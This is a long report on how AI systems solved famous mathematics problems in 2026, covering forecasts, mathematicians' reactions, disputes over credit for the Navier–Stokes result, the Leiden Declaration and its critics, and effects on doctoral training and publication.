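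His best examples come from his own field. He and others now have a complete proof of a result about the stability of black holes, but it runs to well over two thousand pages, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that shows the essential mechanisms. He thinks OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is of little help in understanding real fluids, because the flows that break down in it are highly unphysical and probably very unstable. He would much rather know whether fluids keep flowing smoothly from nearly all starting conditions. That question isn't on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list, and he says it is far beyond both people and AI.

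But Tsimerman predicted that AI would produce definitions and conjectures as well as proofs, and he has built theory himself. He, Benjamin Bakker and Yohan Brunebarbe proved Griffiths's conjecture by developing a framework called o-minimal GAGA, which gave mathematicians a new way to find hidden algebraic structure in certain spaces. To answer Tsimerman, Klainerman has to show both that mathematics is more than theorems and that AI won't learn to do the rest.

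He offers two main arguments for this. One is that training needs a score. A model improves by reducing a number called the loss function, or by earning rewards, and Klainerman asks what the loss function would be for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics. Theories do differ from proofs in this respect. Lean accepts or rejects a proof at once, so a system can try thousands of times and learn from the results, whereas nobody can say for years whether a definition is fruitful. Still, proof length is a partial score, since good definitions make proofs shorter, as Bessis's did, and a computer can easily measure the length of a formalized proof. It would be a crude target, open to the abuse that Tao worries about, but a system could learn something from it.

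Klainerman also argues that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that led to a new concept. This argument seems weaker, because published proofs also leave out most of the thinking, including nearly all of the failed attempts, and models have learned to find proofs anyway.

Tsimerman has heard such arguments before. People first told him that AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest mathematics but would never do research. Quanta Magazine observed that the second claim still seemed reasonable in the summer of 2025, but AI was doing research within months. In May 2026, Gowers took comfort in the unit distance result turning out to be a counterexample, but that comfort lasted only until October.

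On November 23, Anthropic proved a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s, and OpenAI published its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026) explains the conjecture in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The determinant and the permanent are two similar ways to turn a square grid of numbers into a single number. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, the minus signs allow cancellations that make the determinant quick to compute, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the grid's size. Proving this was very different from searching for examples, because it meant ruling out every possible method,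 including those nobody has thought of.

None of this shows that AI can build theories. The closest it has come is probably the code that Moshkovitz found in the Unique Games proof and the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof, and by Gangloff's standard these are new members of familiar categories. In June Jim Portegies, a mathematician in Eindhoven, said in Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration* that AI systems have much more difficulty developing new theories than applying ideas from one area to another. That is still a fair description. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that measures what AI can do, told Understanding AI that mathematicians are tempted to comment on AI's current abilities without asking where they are heading. He thinks the evidence is consistent both with AI stalling at fundamentally new ideas and with it continuing past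 that point.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about people who say nobody ever doubted AI could achieve its latest feat, and who promise to reconsider after the next one. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked at OpenAI, writes in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories is "bound to be disappointed".

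Even if Klainerman is right, his answer may not comfort many of the young people he worries about. Most mathematicians probably spend most of their time solving problems within theories others built. If theory-building is the only work left to people, the profession could survive with far fewer of them.

### How the forecasts of 2026 turned out

Scott Aaronson says in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026) that each time he gives his talk "Are We Cooked?", he has to add the big theorems AI has proved since the last time. Most people who made forecasts in 2026 had no chance to update them.

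Avigad and Tao both predicted AI's progress well. Avigad wrote in March, when the main public evidence was the first round of First Proof, that AI would soon be able to prove theorems better than mathematicians can. Tao predicted in 2023 that AI could be a reliable co-author by 2026.

The cautious forecasts from August did worse. Writers on Schneier on Security judged that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The mathematician Trefor Bazett said of AI replacing human researchers, "Thankfully, we're not close to that yet." The Decoder reported that AI had solved nothing in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's collection of open problems, and that the remaining Millennium Prize Problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people. Noam Brown of OpenAI thought that more computing power might change this. It changed about a month later, if one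 counts the case of Navier–Stokes that OpenAI published on September 8, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

Even people who expected rapid progress were surprised by its speed. Wu had expected something like the October release to come about a year later than it did. On November 19 a dinner guest asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. He woke up the next morning to Alpöge's announcement, he recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

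Klainerman wrote in October that leaving theorem proving entirely to AI was still far from reality. His forecast has held up so far, partly because "entirely" sets such a high bar. OpenAI's model had failed on roughly nine in ten of the problems it tried, and the P versus NP problem is still open. But people hadn't solved those problems either, so the failures don't show that mathematicians are ahead.

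Nearly all of these forecasts were about proving things, and most of those that missed were too cautious. This is a good reason to take Tsimerman seriously, but it is weaker evidence for his full claim, which includes conjectures and definitions, because hardly anyone has a way to measure progress on those. On present evidence, AI is better than nearly all mathematicians at settling precisely stated questions, but nobody has properly tested whether it is better at choosing which questions to ask.

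### A library with every proof

Daniel Litt's essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* considers what would happen if Tsimerman were right about all of it. The title comes from Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library of every possible book. Litt's library has a proof of every theorem, and excellent guides who can find and explain any proof. He thinks a mathematician who walked in would be "unbelievably excited" and would immediately ask how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, or the conjecture they had been obsessed with for years. They would then work until they understood the answers, so in Litt's view the job would be far from done.

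Yehuda Rav had made a similar point in 1999, as Enayat (2026) recalls in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*. Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could decide any mathematical statement. He thought that mathematicians mostly want the methods, distinctions and connections inside a proof, rather than just the theorem it establishes. A machine that could only determine which statements were true would leave out nearly everything they cared about, which Litt's guides would supply.

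The events of November tested Litt's idea on a small scale, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared without anyone to explain it. As he predicted, Rubinstein, Adriazola and others started work within days. But they were already trained mathematicians, like the visitor in Litt's library. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers worries about where the next trained mathematicians will come from.

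He asks readers to imagine a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else, in a world without AI. All the books and papers would survive, but nobody would know what to do with them, and reviving the tradition would take decades. He then imagines a world where AI has made people unwilling to spend the years it takes to become an expert. After a decade or two, the result might be much the same, except that the unread literature would be far larger.

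Gowers thinks mathematicians should try very hard to prevent this, and that doing so will mean giving up some of what they now value, including the ownership of results. If one person gets a model to solve an important problem in a single attempt and another works out how to explain the solution, he would give the second person most of the credit. He suggests that future research mathematicians might choose from a vast amount of AI-generated mathematics and write good books about what they find. But he doubts this too, because he can't see why a later version of ChatGPT wouldn't ask about a reader's tastes and write the ideal textbook for them.

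The pleasure of solving problems has sustained him for forty years, and he would be sad to lose it, but he doesn't think the world should get its mathematics more slowly because a tiny fraction of people love the struggle. He expects AI to overtake people at every part of mathematics eventually, possibly within two or three years, though he hasn't ruled out that "we'll get lucky" and have quite a bit longer.

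Kirwin Hampshire, a mathematician, gives the struggle far more weight in an essay described by The Decoder, because for him creating new mathematics is a way to approach the divine. He also imagines a Library of Babel, but in his, whenever an author starts a story, a demonic librarian finishes it in a million variations. Hampshire thinks that authors would probably go on writing, and asks why anyone would want to put them through it. Many mathematicians want both to understand things, like Litt's visitor, and to make them, like Hampshire's author, so it isn't surprising that the same library sounds wonderful to some of them and horrible to others.

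Barak has a more practical reason for keeping people involved. Research done out of curiosity can prove useful in ways nobody predicted, often only after decades. Hardy was sure in 1940 that number theory had no military use, and it now underlies much of cryptography. So if universities replaced their mathematicians with AI systems, they wouldn't know for a long time whether they had lost anything. Barak expects teaching to matter as much as ever, and he thinks people will keep up by inventing better abstractions, as they did when they compressed centuries of physics into an undergraduate course. He rejects the mathematician Weinreich's proposal for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", under which departments would reserve some posts for people who avoid AI. He says anyone who cares about the applications of mathematics can't ignore discoveries just because a machine helped make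 them.

In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson points out that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's October results, they could use them to do many new things. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central to mathematics, but admits that this reason doesn't apply to anyone happy to let AI do the understanding too.

### Shock, sadness and a few calm users

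The hosts of Proofs and Prompts started collecting reactions within two days of the October release and asked for the community's "gut feeling". Henry Bradford mainly felt disoriented and bewildered. He feared that bright young people would no longer have enough reason to put in the years of effort mathematics takes, and wanted the profession to agree on a realistic way for them to establish themselves. Nicholas Williams was sad that problem solving no longer set mathematicians apart, and insisted that human understanding must always be the end goal. Tim Santens had thought of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction".

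Wu, a specialist, wrote that he woke up that day, the last of a national holiday in China, to many messages containing the same PDF. One of the solved problems asked whether Thompson's group F, a much-studied infinite group, is amenable (roughly, whether it has a consistent way of taking averages). He had tried many times to settle this with ChatGPT. He wrote that the rest of the day felt long.

Such reactions are fairly good evidence that the results mattered, because people who have worked on a problem for years have reason to play down a machine's solution, and these people did not. They are poor evidence about the future, because people rarely have a considered view of the next decade two days after a shock, and more shocks followed. In August a mathematician who writes as tasmin said of OpenAI's first ten results, which had cost roughly $2,000 in computing, "This ruined my morning,"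 and reported in the same piece, *Mathematicians need to act*, that top mathematicians were just as upset. By November Aaronson, who hardly drinks, was joking about the wine in his kitchen.

Mathematicians who used AI in their projects tended to sound calmer. Pixton (2026) wrote in August that language models had begun to improve his understanding of mathematics on balance, though the effect was still relatively small. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex, which he uses to search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review his drafts. He told Understanding AI that he wants it to work on his ideas, not replace them.

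Gowers has twice seen GPT-5.6 Pro solve, on its first attempt, a problem he liked and had thought hard about. He found this strange and not particularly pleasant, but he was also quite pleased to see the problems solved. He had often felt something similar when another person solved a problem before he did.

Avigad told Understanding AI that people early in their careers are generally more anxious because they are less established. This is plausible, and it fits a letter that Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026) published in February, in which a young aspiring researcher feared that AI models would soon make people like them useless. But much of what we hear about the fears of young mathematicians comes from older ones, such as Bradford's concern for the next generation and Klainerman's remarks about demoralised students. Nor do the more secure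 mathematicians always worry less. Tsimerman has about as much security as a mathematician can get and is the gloomiest about the profession of the people discussed here, while Neckrasov hasn't finished his doctorate and sounds content.

### Nobody has done a proper survey

No mathematical society appears to have published a survey asking its members whether they expect AI to replace them. The evidence comes from people who chose to write essays or sent in short reactions, and from journalists' interviews.

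Understanding AI published the broadest set of interviews. Its reporter spoke to more than 20 people at the July congress, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors, and was surprised that many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future. The interviewees were not a random sample, and people who travel to a big congress may be unusually attached to their subject. The interviews also took place before AI solved any Millennium Prize Problem, so some may since have changed their minds. After the October release, more than three dozen mathematicians spoke to The Verge and called it overwhelming, surreal and unprecedented, according to Signal Desk. Those interviews have almost the opposite bias, because reporters were asking about a single astonishing event.

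The Proofs and Prompts reactions can't show whether expectations differ by career stage, because the hosts left out everyone's affiliation and seniority to show that mathematicians were "all in this together". The Leiden Declaration has more than 3,000 signatures, but signatories don't commit to any forecast. Gowers took part in the workshop that led to it and is glad it exists, but he didn't sign it.

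Researchers have collected more systematic data on how people use AI. In October 2025, Li invited mathematicians and formalization experts to fill in a questionnaire for a team of doctoral students about which AI tools they used and what they wanted next (*Survey on AI Tools in Mathematics*, 2025). *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) includes a small survey in which 18 people named at least one specific AI tool. They named GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT most often, though the survey had suggested examples to them.

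The largest sample comes from *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which used an AI model to extract disclosures of AI use from all 32,944 papers with a mathematics label posted to one preprint server between March 1 and August 20, 2026. These disclosures can show how many authors report using AI and for what, but not how many expect AI to replace them.

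## Credit, authorship and the power of AI companies

When authors disclose how they used AI, readers can judge how much of a paper is the author's own work. Such disclosure requires an author, and OpenAI named none for the 722 manuscripts it released in October.

### What colleagues learned from a name

As long as every proof had a human author, colleagues knew from the name on a paper who had priority, whom to ask about a doubtful step, and who would have to repair the proof if it was wrong. They could also assume that the author understood the result. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), Max Weinreich of the City University of New York explains that it made sense to judge mathematicians by their papers, even though they most value the activity of doing mathematics, because a paper certified that somebody had done it.

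Arguments over credit were about individuals whose contributions anyone could look up. Perelman turned down the million-dollar prize for the Poincaré conjecture because the Clay Mathematics Institute had left out Richard Hamilton, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Hamilton had introduced Ricci flow, an equation that gradually evens out the shape of a space, and Perelman's proof depends on it.

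The October release resolved many open problems in Henry Wilton's field. In Proofs and Prompts, he complained that OpenAI had refused to name authors, which he said implied that mathematics is no longer a human endeavour. He also objected that the company hadn't submitted the results to journals or explained how it selected the problems or how often the model failed.

The prompts that OpenAI withheld also matter for credit, because a prompt can contain most of an idea. Someone who suggests combining two particular methods may have contributed the main insight, while someone who types "settle this conjecture" has contributed very little to the proof. A reader who sees only the finished manuscript can't tell which happened.

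There is a case for leaving the names off. If nearly all the results came from one agent and one prompt, as OpenAI says, an employee who signed as the author would be claiming ideas that no one on the staff had. OpenAI did remove the three manuscripts with a sign error, so it takes some responsibility for the work, as a manufacturer does for a faulty product. But that kind of responsibility doesn't give mathematicians an author who can explain why a lemma is true.

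### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had started preparing for such questions a year earlier. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists attended a workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, organised by Akshay Venkatesh and four others. As the organisers recall in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026), some participants looked forward to handing over the tedious parts of writing proofs, while others thought those parts might contain something essential to the craft. The participants broadly agreed that mathematicians' values, rather than developers' commercial interests, should determine how the field adopts new technology. The organisers proposed a statement of ethical principles that mathematicians would keep up to date. They compared it to the 1975 Asilomar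 conference, where biologists discussed precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA.

Sixteen researchers from fifteen universities then spent eight months writing the declaration, with Jim Portegies as convenor. Leiden University (2026) presented it as a response to questions such as who gets the credit for a correct AI proof and who is responsible for a wrong one. Michael Harris of Columbia University, a member of the group, wrote in Silicon Reckoner (2026) that the work took longer than expected because people with very different relations to AI debated the scope at length.

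The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on June 2, 2026, aims to protect the certainty and understanding that people get from proofs, as well as attribution, openness, proper evaluation and mathematicians' freedom to choose their own questions. It says that each result should have specific authors who take both the credit and the responsibility, and that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument, however long it is.

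They therefore advise individual mathematicians to give no credit to automated systems and to include a section in each paper disclosing the software and computing resources they used. In their view, authors remain solely responsible for the correctness of the paper and for citing earlier work, even if a model wrote the argument. Since models often fail to cite the people whose ideas they use, authors should search for those people and say so openly when they can't find a satisfactory attribution.

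The group also asked mathematical societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication, to consider requiring a human description of the central argument in any automated proof, and to let authors keep their work out of training data. They want public research laboratories that are financially independent of industry. They ask companies to meet the standards that mathematicians expect of colleagues and to leave staff free to criticise their employers.

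OpenAI's October release departed from much of this. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came closer, since he put his name to it and published everything needed to check it, but without a readable paper. The rule on credit bars Claude from being an author, but it doesn't settle how much credit Alpöge should get for the chain of theta lifts, which he says Claude proposed. The Leiden Declaration says of such cases that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". That is fair to the number theorists whose papers Claude learned from, but it gives a prize committee little help in dividing the credit.

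The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medal, endorsed the text. Its vice president, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote that mathematics "is, and should always remain, a profoundly human endeavour". *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reported more than 2,300 signatories by mid-June, and the total later passed 3,000. The signatories range from doctoral students to full professors, and The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* reported that the Fields medallist Peter Scholze is among them.

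### Those who wanted more

Few of the people who didn't sign seem to have explained why in print. Gowers, who took part in the workshop but didn't sign, would give up the ownership of results altogether. That is hard to reconcile with the working group's insistence on named authors, but it may not be his reason for not signing.

Weinreich thinks the declaration is too weak. He describes it as an opt-in statement that leaves signatories "generous room for interpretation", which seems accurate. A signatory can have a model write every proof in their papers, disclose this each time, and still follow most of the recommendations.

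Weinreich argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics because he thinks people come to understand a proof by writing it, and can't get the same understanding from reading someone else's. He compares the mathematician who publishes a model's work to a novice playing two chess grandmasters at once. The novice copies each grandmaster's moves against the other and is sure to get a win and a loss, or two draws, without understanding either game. His example is Tao's post explaining the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, in which Tao disclosed that he was reporting explanations he had obtained from AI.

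The comparison seems unfair to Tao. The novice learns nothing from passing on moves, whereas Tao could question the model until he understood the explanation and could tell when it was wrong. The comparison better fits someone who posts a proof of an Erdős problem and then admits they aren't qualified to vouch for it.

If AI use becomes normal anyway, Weinreich would replace authorship with co-ownership. Anyone who proved to a journal that they understood a result as thoroughly as we now expect of an author could become a co-owner, even years after publication. He concedes that this would take an immense amount of time, because explaining one paper fully to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course. By this standard the Riemann proof would have no owner yet, since even Alpöge hasn't mastered all of it. Weinreich's proposal would reward the work that Tao and Gowers want to reward and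 prevent a company from owning a theorem simply by proving it first.

About 150 mathematicians wrote to Weinreich after he circulated the essay. On September 9, the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, more than 100 people launched the Association for Human Mathematics. They say they want to protect mathematics as a human endeavour and keep the profession independent of corporate interests. Proofs and Prompts' *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) announced working groups on teaching, hiring and journals.

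Joining the Association for Human Mathematics commits people to more than signing the declaration does. According to the association's *Members* page, members publicly promise not to provide AI companies with labour, knowledge, advice or publicity, and not to publish mathematical texts that a model generated, including referee reports and lecture notes. They may still ask a model for help in finding a proof, but those who want to rule that out as well can join an AI-free caucus.

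By October 21 the association had 1,008 members, 654 of them in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). That is about a third as many people as signed the Leiden Declaration, which is a lot for a commitment that requires members to give something up. Harris told Coda Story in August that resistance to any use of AI was growing, especially among the young.

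### Who solved the Navier–Stokes problem?

The Millennium Prize question about the Navier–Stokes equations is, roughly, whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time by speeding up without limit at some point. Proving any one of the four statements in the official description solves the problem. In two of them, C and D, the solver may choose a smooth external force that pushes on the fluid. OpenAI's model proved both, starting from a fluid at rest, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains. The proofs don't settle whether a flow can break down without an external force.

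Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed this approach of choosing a force, according to Scientific American. They had produced breakdowns with forces that weren't smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, working together in a private capacity, used language models from several companies to extend the method to smooth forces. Late on September 7 they announced a breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Twelve hours later, OpenAI announced that it had solved Navier–Stokes, according to Quanta Magazine.

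According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize*, OpenAI says it started work on September 1 after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and realised only later that the rumours were about Alpöge and Buckmaster. About 10,000 agents then worked on the problem for 88 hours. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but didn't contribute subject expertise, and the computing cost at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic.

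Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it had learned about from his work with Alpöge. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that he also asked whether the drafts the two had entered into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have contributed. He said that he didn't know the answers and wasn't accusing anyone. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, told reporters that the company's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means.

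They also disagree about what was said on the phone two days before the announcement. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result that would acknowledge that the company's model had solved the problem. He also alleges that Bubeck wanted Alpöge left out because Alpöge works for Anthropic, and that Bubeck asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster threatened to go public. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies trying to strip anyone of credit for their own work and apologises for one remark. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly supported him.

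Buckmaster says he declined the offer. If his account of it is right, he could have become the author of a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem without having seen the proof.

The approach came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, as Buckmaster himself insists, and OpenAI's agents did nearly all the work of turning it into a solution. It is harder to judge how much the rumours helped. Buckmaster thought OpenAI's choice of a forced problem was suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else pursuing it. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work, so a model could have found the approach without any leak. A rumour can also help without containing any mathematics, since a company is more willing to spend $10 million on a problem it thinks someone has just solved. Alpöge had the same kind of advantage when he reproduced OpenAI's August results.

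### Will the Clay Mathematics Institute pay?

OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the Millennium Prize. Nobody can apply for the prize, because the Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't accept submissions and instead watches what mathematicians publish. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) requires a two-year wait after publication, so even if a journal published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in early 2027, nobody could receive the money before 2029.

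The rules refer to persons and their heirs, and don't mention AI. The institute can give a prize to one person, divide it among several, or give none if it can't decide who deserves the credit. It also promises to consider carefully whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier, and may recommend including those people in the award. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) noticed that the Navier–Stokes prize could therefore go to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose programme led to the solution. That would be a good way to resolve the question, and would treat them better than Hamilton, who received no share of the prize for the Poincaré conjecture.

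The Clay Mathematics Institute has made no promises. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), posted on December 4, calls Alpöge's announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It acknowledges that the institute's rules were written when formal verification was much less developed, but says that their principles still hold and concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". This suggests that a proof checked only by Lean won't be enough.

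So whether Alpöge can win may depend on Rubinstein, Adriazola and others who are explaining his proof. The rules let the institute share a prize with people whose insights came before a solution, but have no such provision for people who make it understandable afterwards. The mathematicians doing the work the institute is waiting for may well get nothing, like those who filled in the details of Perelman's proof.

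### Famous problems as advertising

Computer scientists have wanted AI to conquer mathematics since the 1950s, "as both a challenge and a trophy", according to an essay in Boston Review. Late in that decade, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon predicted that computers would match people at mathematics, music, chess and psychotherapy within ten years. Weinreich offers several reasons why companies have now concentrated on mathematics ahead of, say, medicine. Mathematics does not require a body, and the public considers it extremely difficult. Theorems have no immediate commercial value, so companies can give them away without losing profit. The companies also already employed mathematicians, who knew which results would impress their former colleagues.

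Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Coda Story that AI companies' sales pitch is that a company that has solved mathematics can solve everything. The Association for Human Mathematics accuses the industry of using mathematics to advertise its products, whatever the consequences for mathematicians. Wilton accuses OpenAI of sacrificing the mathematical community's structures to its financial interests.

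AI companies have so far mostly pursued problems that mathematicians had already made famous, such as those of Riemann, Erdős and the Clay Mathematics Institute. In that sense the profession still chooses what to admire, and the companies benefit from its choices. But the companies now decide when a problem stops being available. The Leiden Declaration working group also fears a slower effect, that researchers will come to prefer questions machines can answer because those attract money and attention. Commelin and colleagues describe this as means reshaping ends. It is plausible, but a few months is too short a time for it to show in what mathematicians choose to study.

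More than two dozen Fields medallists signed "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", an open letter published on September 11, which warned that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. About 8,000 people had endorsed it by late September. On September 21, nine leading mathematicians set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts. TechSpot reports that OpenAI helped to assemble the group.

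The advisory group heard from hundreds of researchers and issued guidelines about a week before the October release. Its central request was that companies "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". OpenAI said it had followed the group's recommendations on how to publish, but it rejected this request. It argued that it has to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for those fields faster.

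OpenAI has a point that companies must test their models on hard problems for anyone to know what the models can do. But a company can do that without publishing hundreds of solutions at once. First Proof's problems, which are solved but unpublished, allow such tests without using up anyone's open problems. This method will work less well as models overtake the people who write the questions, and OpenAI may think they already have.

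Although OpenAI had taken some of the advice, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *Statements* (2026) that the company had drawn legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring the central premise of its position. The association called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

Independence from AI companies is hard to achieve in practice. According to Johnson, First Proof was supposed to give mathematicians back some control over the story that companies were telling. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded it, as Weinreich points out. The directors took no pay, but some of the money went to research grants for the referees who graded the systems. The referees failed many answers, and the funding doesn't make their grades wrong, but even the profession's own test depended on the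 companies it was meant to check.

### Mathematicians who join the companies

Jacob Tsimerman received his Fields Medal and announced a few hours later that he was joining OpenAI. One mathematics professor gave Coda Story a scathing opinion of this off the record. The timing was excellent for OpenAI, which wants to be known for solving mathematics.

Tsimerman's own reasons have little to do with mathematics. He has written extensively about his fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and he is taking academic leave to work on safety. If he is right that AI will surpass mathematicians by 2028, preventing a catastrophe is surely a better use of those two years than proving another theorem. Weinreich thinks that when a medallist stops taking students and then leaves for an AI company, it shows that the technology is killing the practice of mathematics. He also rejects the assumption, which he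 attributes to Tsimerman and Tao, that mathematicians have no choice but to use it.

Tsimerman is the most prominent case. Alpöge works for Anthropic, Bubeck moved into the industry earlier, and others keep their university posts while consulting or appearing in company videos, as Tao did for OpenAI. The Leiden Declaration working group notes that companies offer high salaries, computing power and interesting problems while universities are short of money and academic jobs are insecure, and it doesn't condemn people for working with them. The Boston Review essay estimates that the market value of AI-for-mathematics ventures could pay for 200 doctorates a year for 500 years. Cuts to American graduate programmes had just eliminated that many in one year.

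These moves also complicate credit. Alpöge's work with Buckmaster was private, but if Buckmaster's account is correct, a competitor of Alpöge's employer still treated his job there as a reason to keep his name off a paper. Universities compete too, but a Princeton mathematician wouldn't normally expect Harvard to ask for that.

### Klainerman's consortium

Sergiu Klainerman wants mathematicians to be able to use powerful AI without having to trust the companies. In his essay criticising Tsimerman's forecasts, he proposes an academic consortium of the US National Science Foundation, American universities, the Simons Foundation and other private institutions. It would negotiate protected access to commercial models, run models itself, or pay for their development. Researchers would have enforceable guarantees that nobody could train a model on their unpublished ideas or share those ideas without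 their consent. He also wants mathematicians to refuse to work with companies that don't meet agreed standards of verification and attribution.

Klainerman uses AI constantly to check calculations and test examples, and says he would welcome access to OpenAI's internal model because it would give him more time for the concepts he enjoys. His plan resembles the Leiden working group's call for independent laboratories, but gives more weight to confidentiality.

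The guarantees would address the worry about Codex, but not the rumours that, by OpenAI's account, prompted its work on Navier–Stokes. Klainerman recognises this difficulty. Someone who hears an idea in a lecture can now have AI develop it into a theorem before the speaker can, and if the credit goes to whoever finishes first, people will stop giving such lectures. He cites the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin, who said that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field and fears that mathematicians will become afraid to share ideas that companies could use.

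Klainerman leaves it to mathematicians to develop better measures of success. Gowers suggests giving most of the credit to whoever explains a proof. This and Weinreich's idea of co-ownership would both reduce the reward for being the first to finish someone else's idea. A consortium could adopt such a rule for its own members, but it couldn't impose one on a company that can spend $10 million on a single problem and doesn't want the prize.

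## Jobs, doctoral training and publication

Rules about credit matter most to people without a permanent job. A young mathematician usually spends several years on a doctorate and a few more in temporary research posts, then competes for a post that can lead to tenure, a job close to permanent. At each step someone more senior decides whether they can go on, and the main evidence has been what they have proved.

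### The starter problem

Most doctorates begin with a problem that the supervisor expects the student to be able to solve. The student might extend a published proof to a slightly more general case, or try a technique from one field in another. Hardly anyone is waiting for the answer. Students do this work to absorb the techniques of their field and learn how to write original mathematics, according to the writer tasmin, whom Coda Story identifies as Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).

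Chu points out that models are best at these problems. In First Proof, three of the four AI systems solved Richard Schwartz's problem about paper Möbius bands, which was close to a typical starter problem. A supervisor can still set such a problem as an exercise, but the student will know that a machine could answer it within a day, and a journal may not want the result.

Chu fears that the minimum standard for a publishable result will rise beyond what a beginner can do. Chu reports that Timothy Gowers is more hopeful. If the new standard is to prove something with a model's help that the model couldn't prove alone, Gowers thinks it may be much easier to meet than the old one. But a doctorate takes years, so a student who chooses a topic in 2026 has to guess what models won't be able to do alone in 2030.

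Jacob Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students, or at least those who weren't engaging with AI, according to Cohen's *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (2026).

*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes a different kind of training, in which a faculty member leads a small lab of students who share a background. Etingof and Gerovitch run PRIMES, an MIT programme in which high-school students do research. In the proposed lab, the group first discusses a question without AI while the students take notes. The leader then gives the notes to a model and asks for a response. Different students check and study different parts of the response, and the group writes up whatever passes their checks in a shared document that everyone keeps revising. Etingof and Gerovitch would judge the lab partly by how much its members had learned. They also argue that a thesis "need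 not contain the first proof of anything", because its originality can lie in a question, a method or a connection.

This would make the starter problem less important, but it wouldn't replace everything the problem taught. Students in the lab practise judging and explaining arguments, but the starter problem also taught them what it is like to be stuck for weeks with nobody to ask. The mathematician Josephine Yu, quoted in an essay by Matthew Baker, thinks graduate students need that time to struggle and says AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation". Etingof and Gerovitch agree that solving problems remains essential as training. They would have students use AI for hints instead of solutions, and would add oral examinations to supervised written ones.

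The same difficulty starts before the doctorate. Chu writes that many universities are seeing more undergraduates hand in perfect homework and then do extremely poorly in in-person exams. Supervisors may therefore have to teach new doctoral students things that an undergraduate degree used to guarantee they knew.

### The first paper

Po-Ling Loh, a professor in Cambridge's Statistical Laboratory, described in a column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics how quickly AI made papers easier to produce. In February 2026 GPT-5.3 helped her write a proof that might otherwise have taken her a week, although at one point it mistook a convex function for a concave one and gave a false proof of the opposite of what she wanted. In May GPT-5.5 could produce sophisticated, rigorous papers within days, and by July GPT-5.6 could do so in hours or minutes. Loh could live with this herself, since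 she would still enjoy teaching, but she was upset that she could no longer picture a future in academic research for the students and postdocs she mentors.

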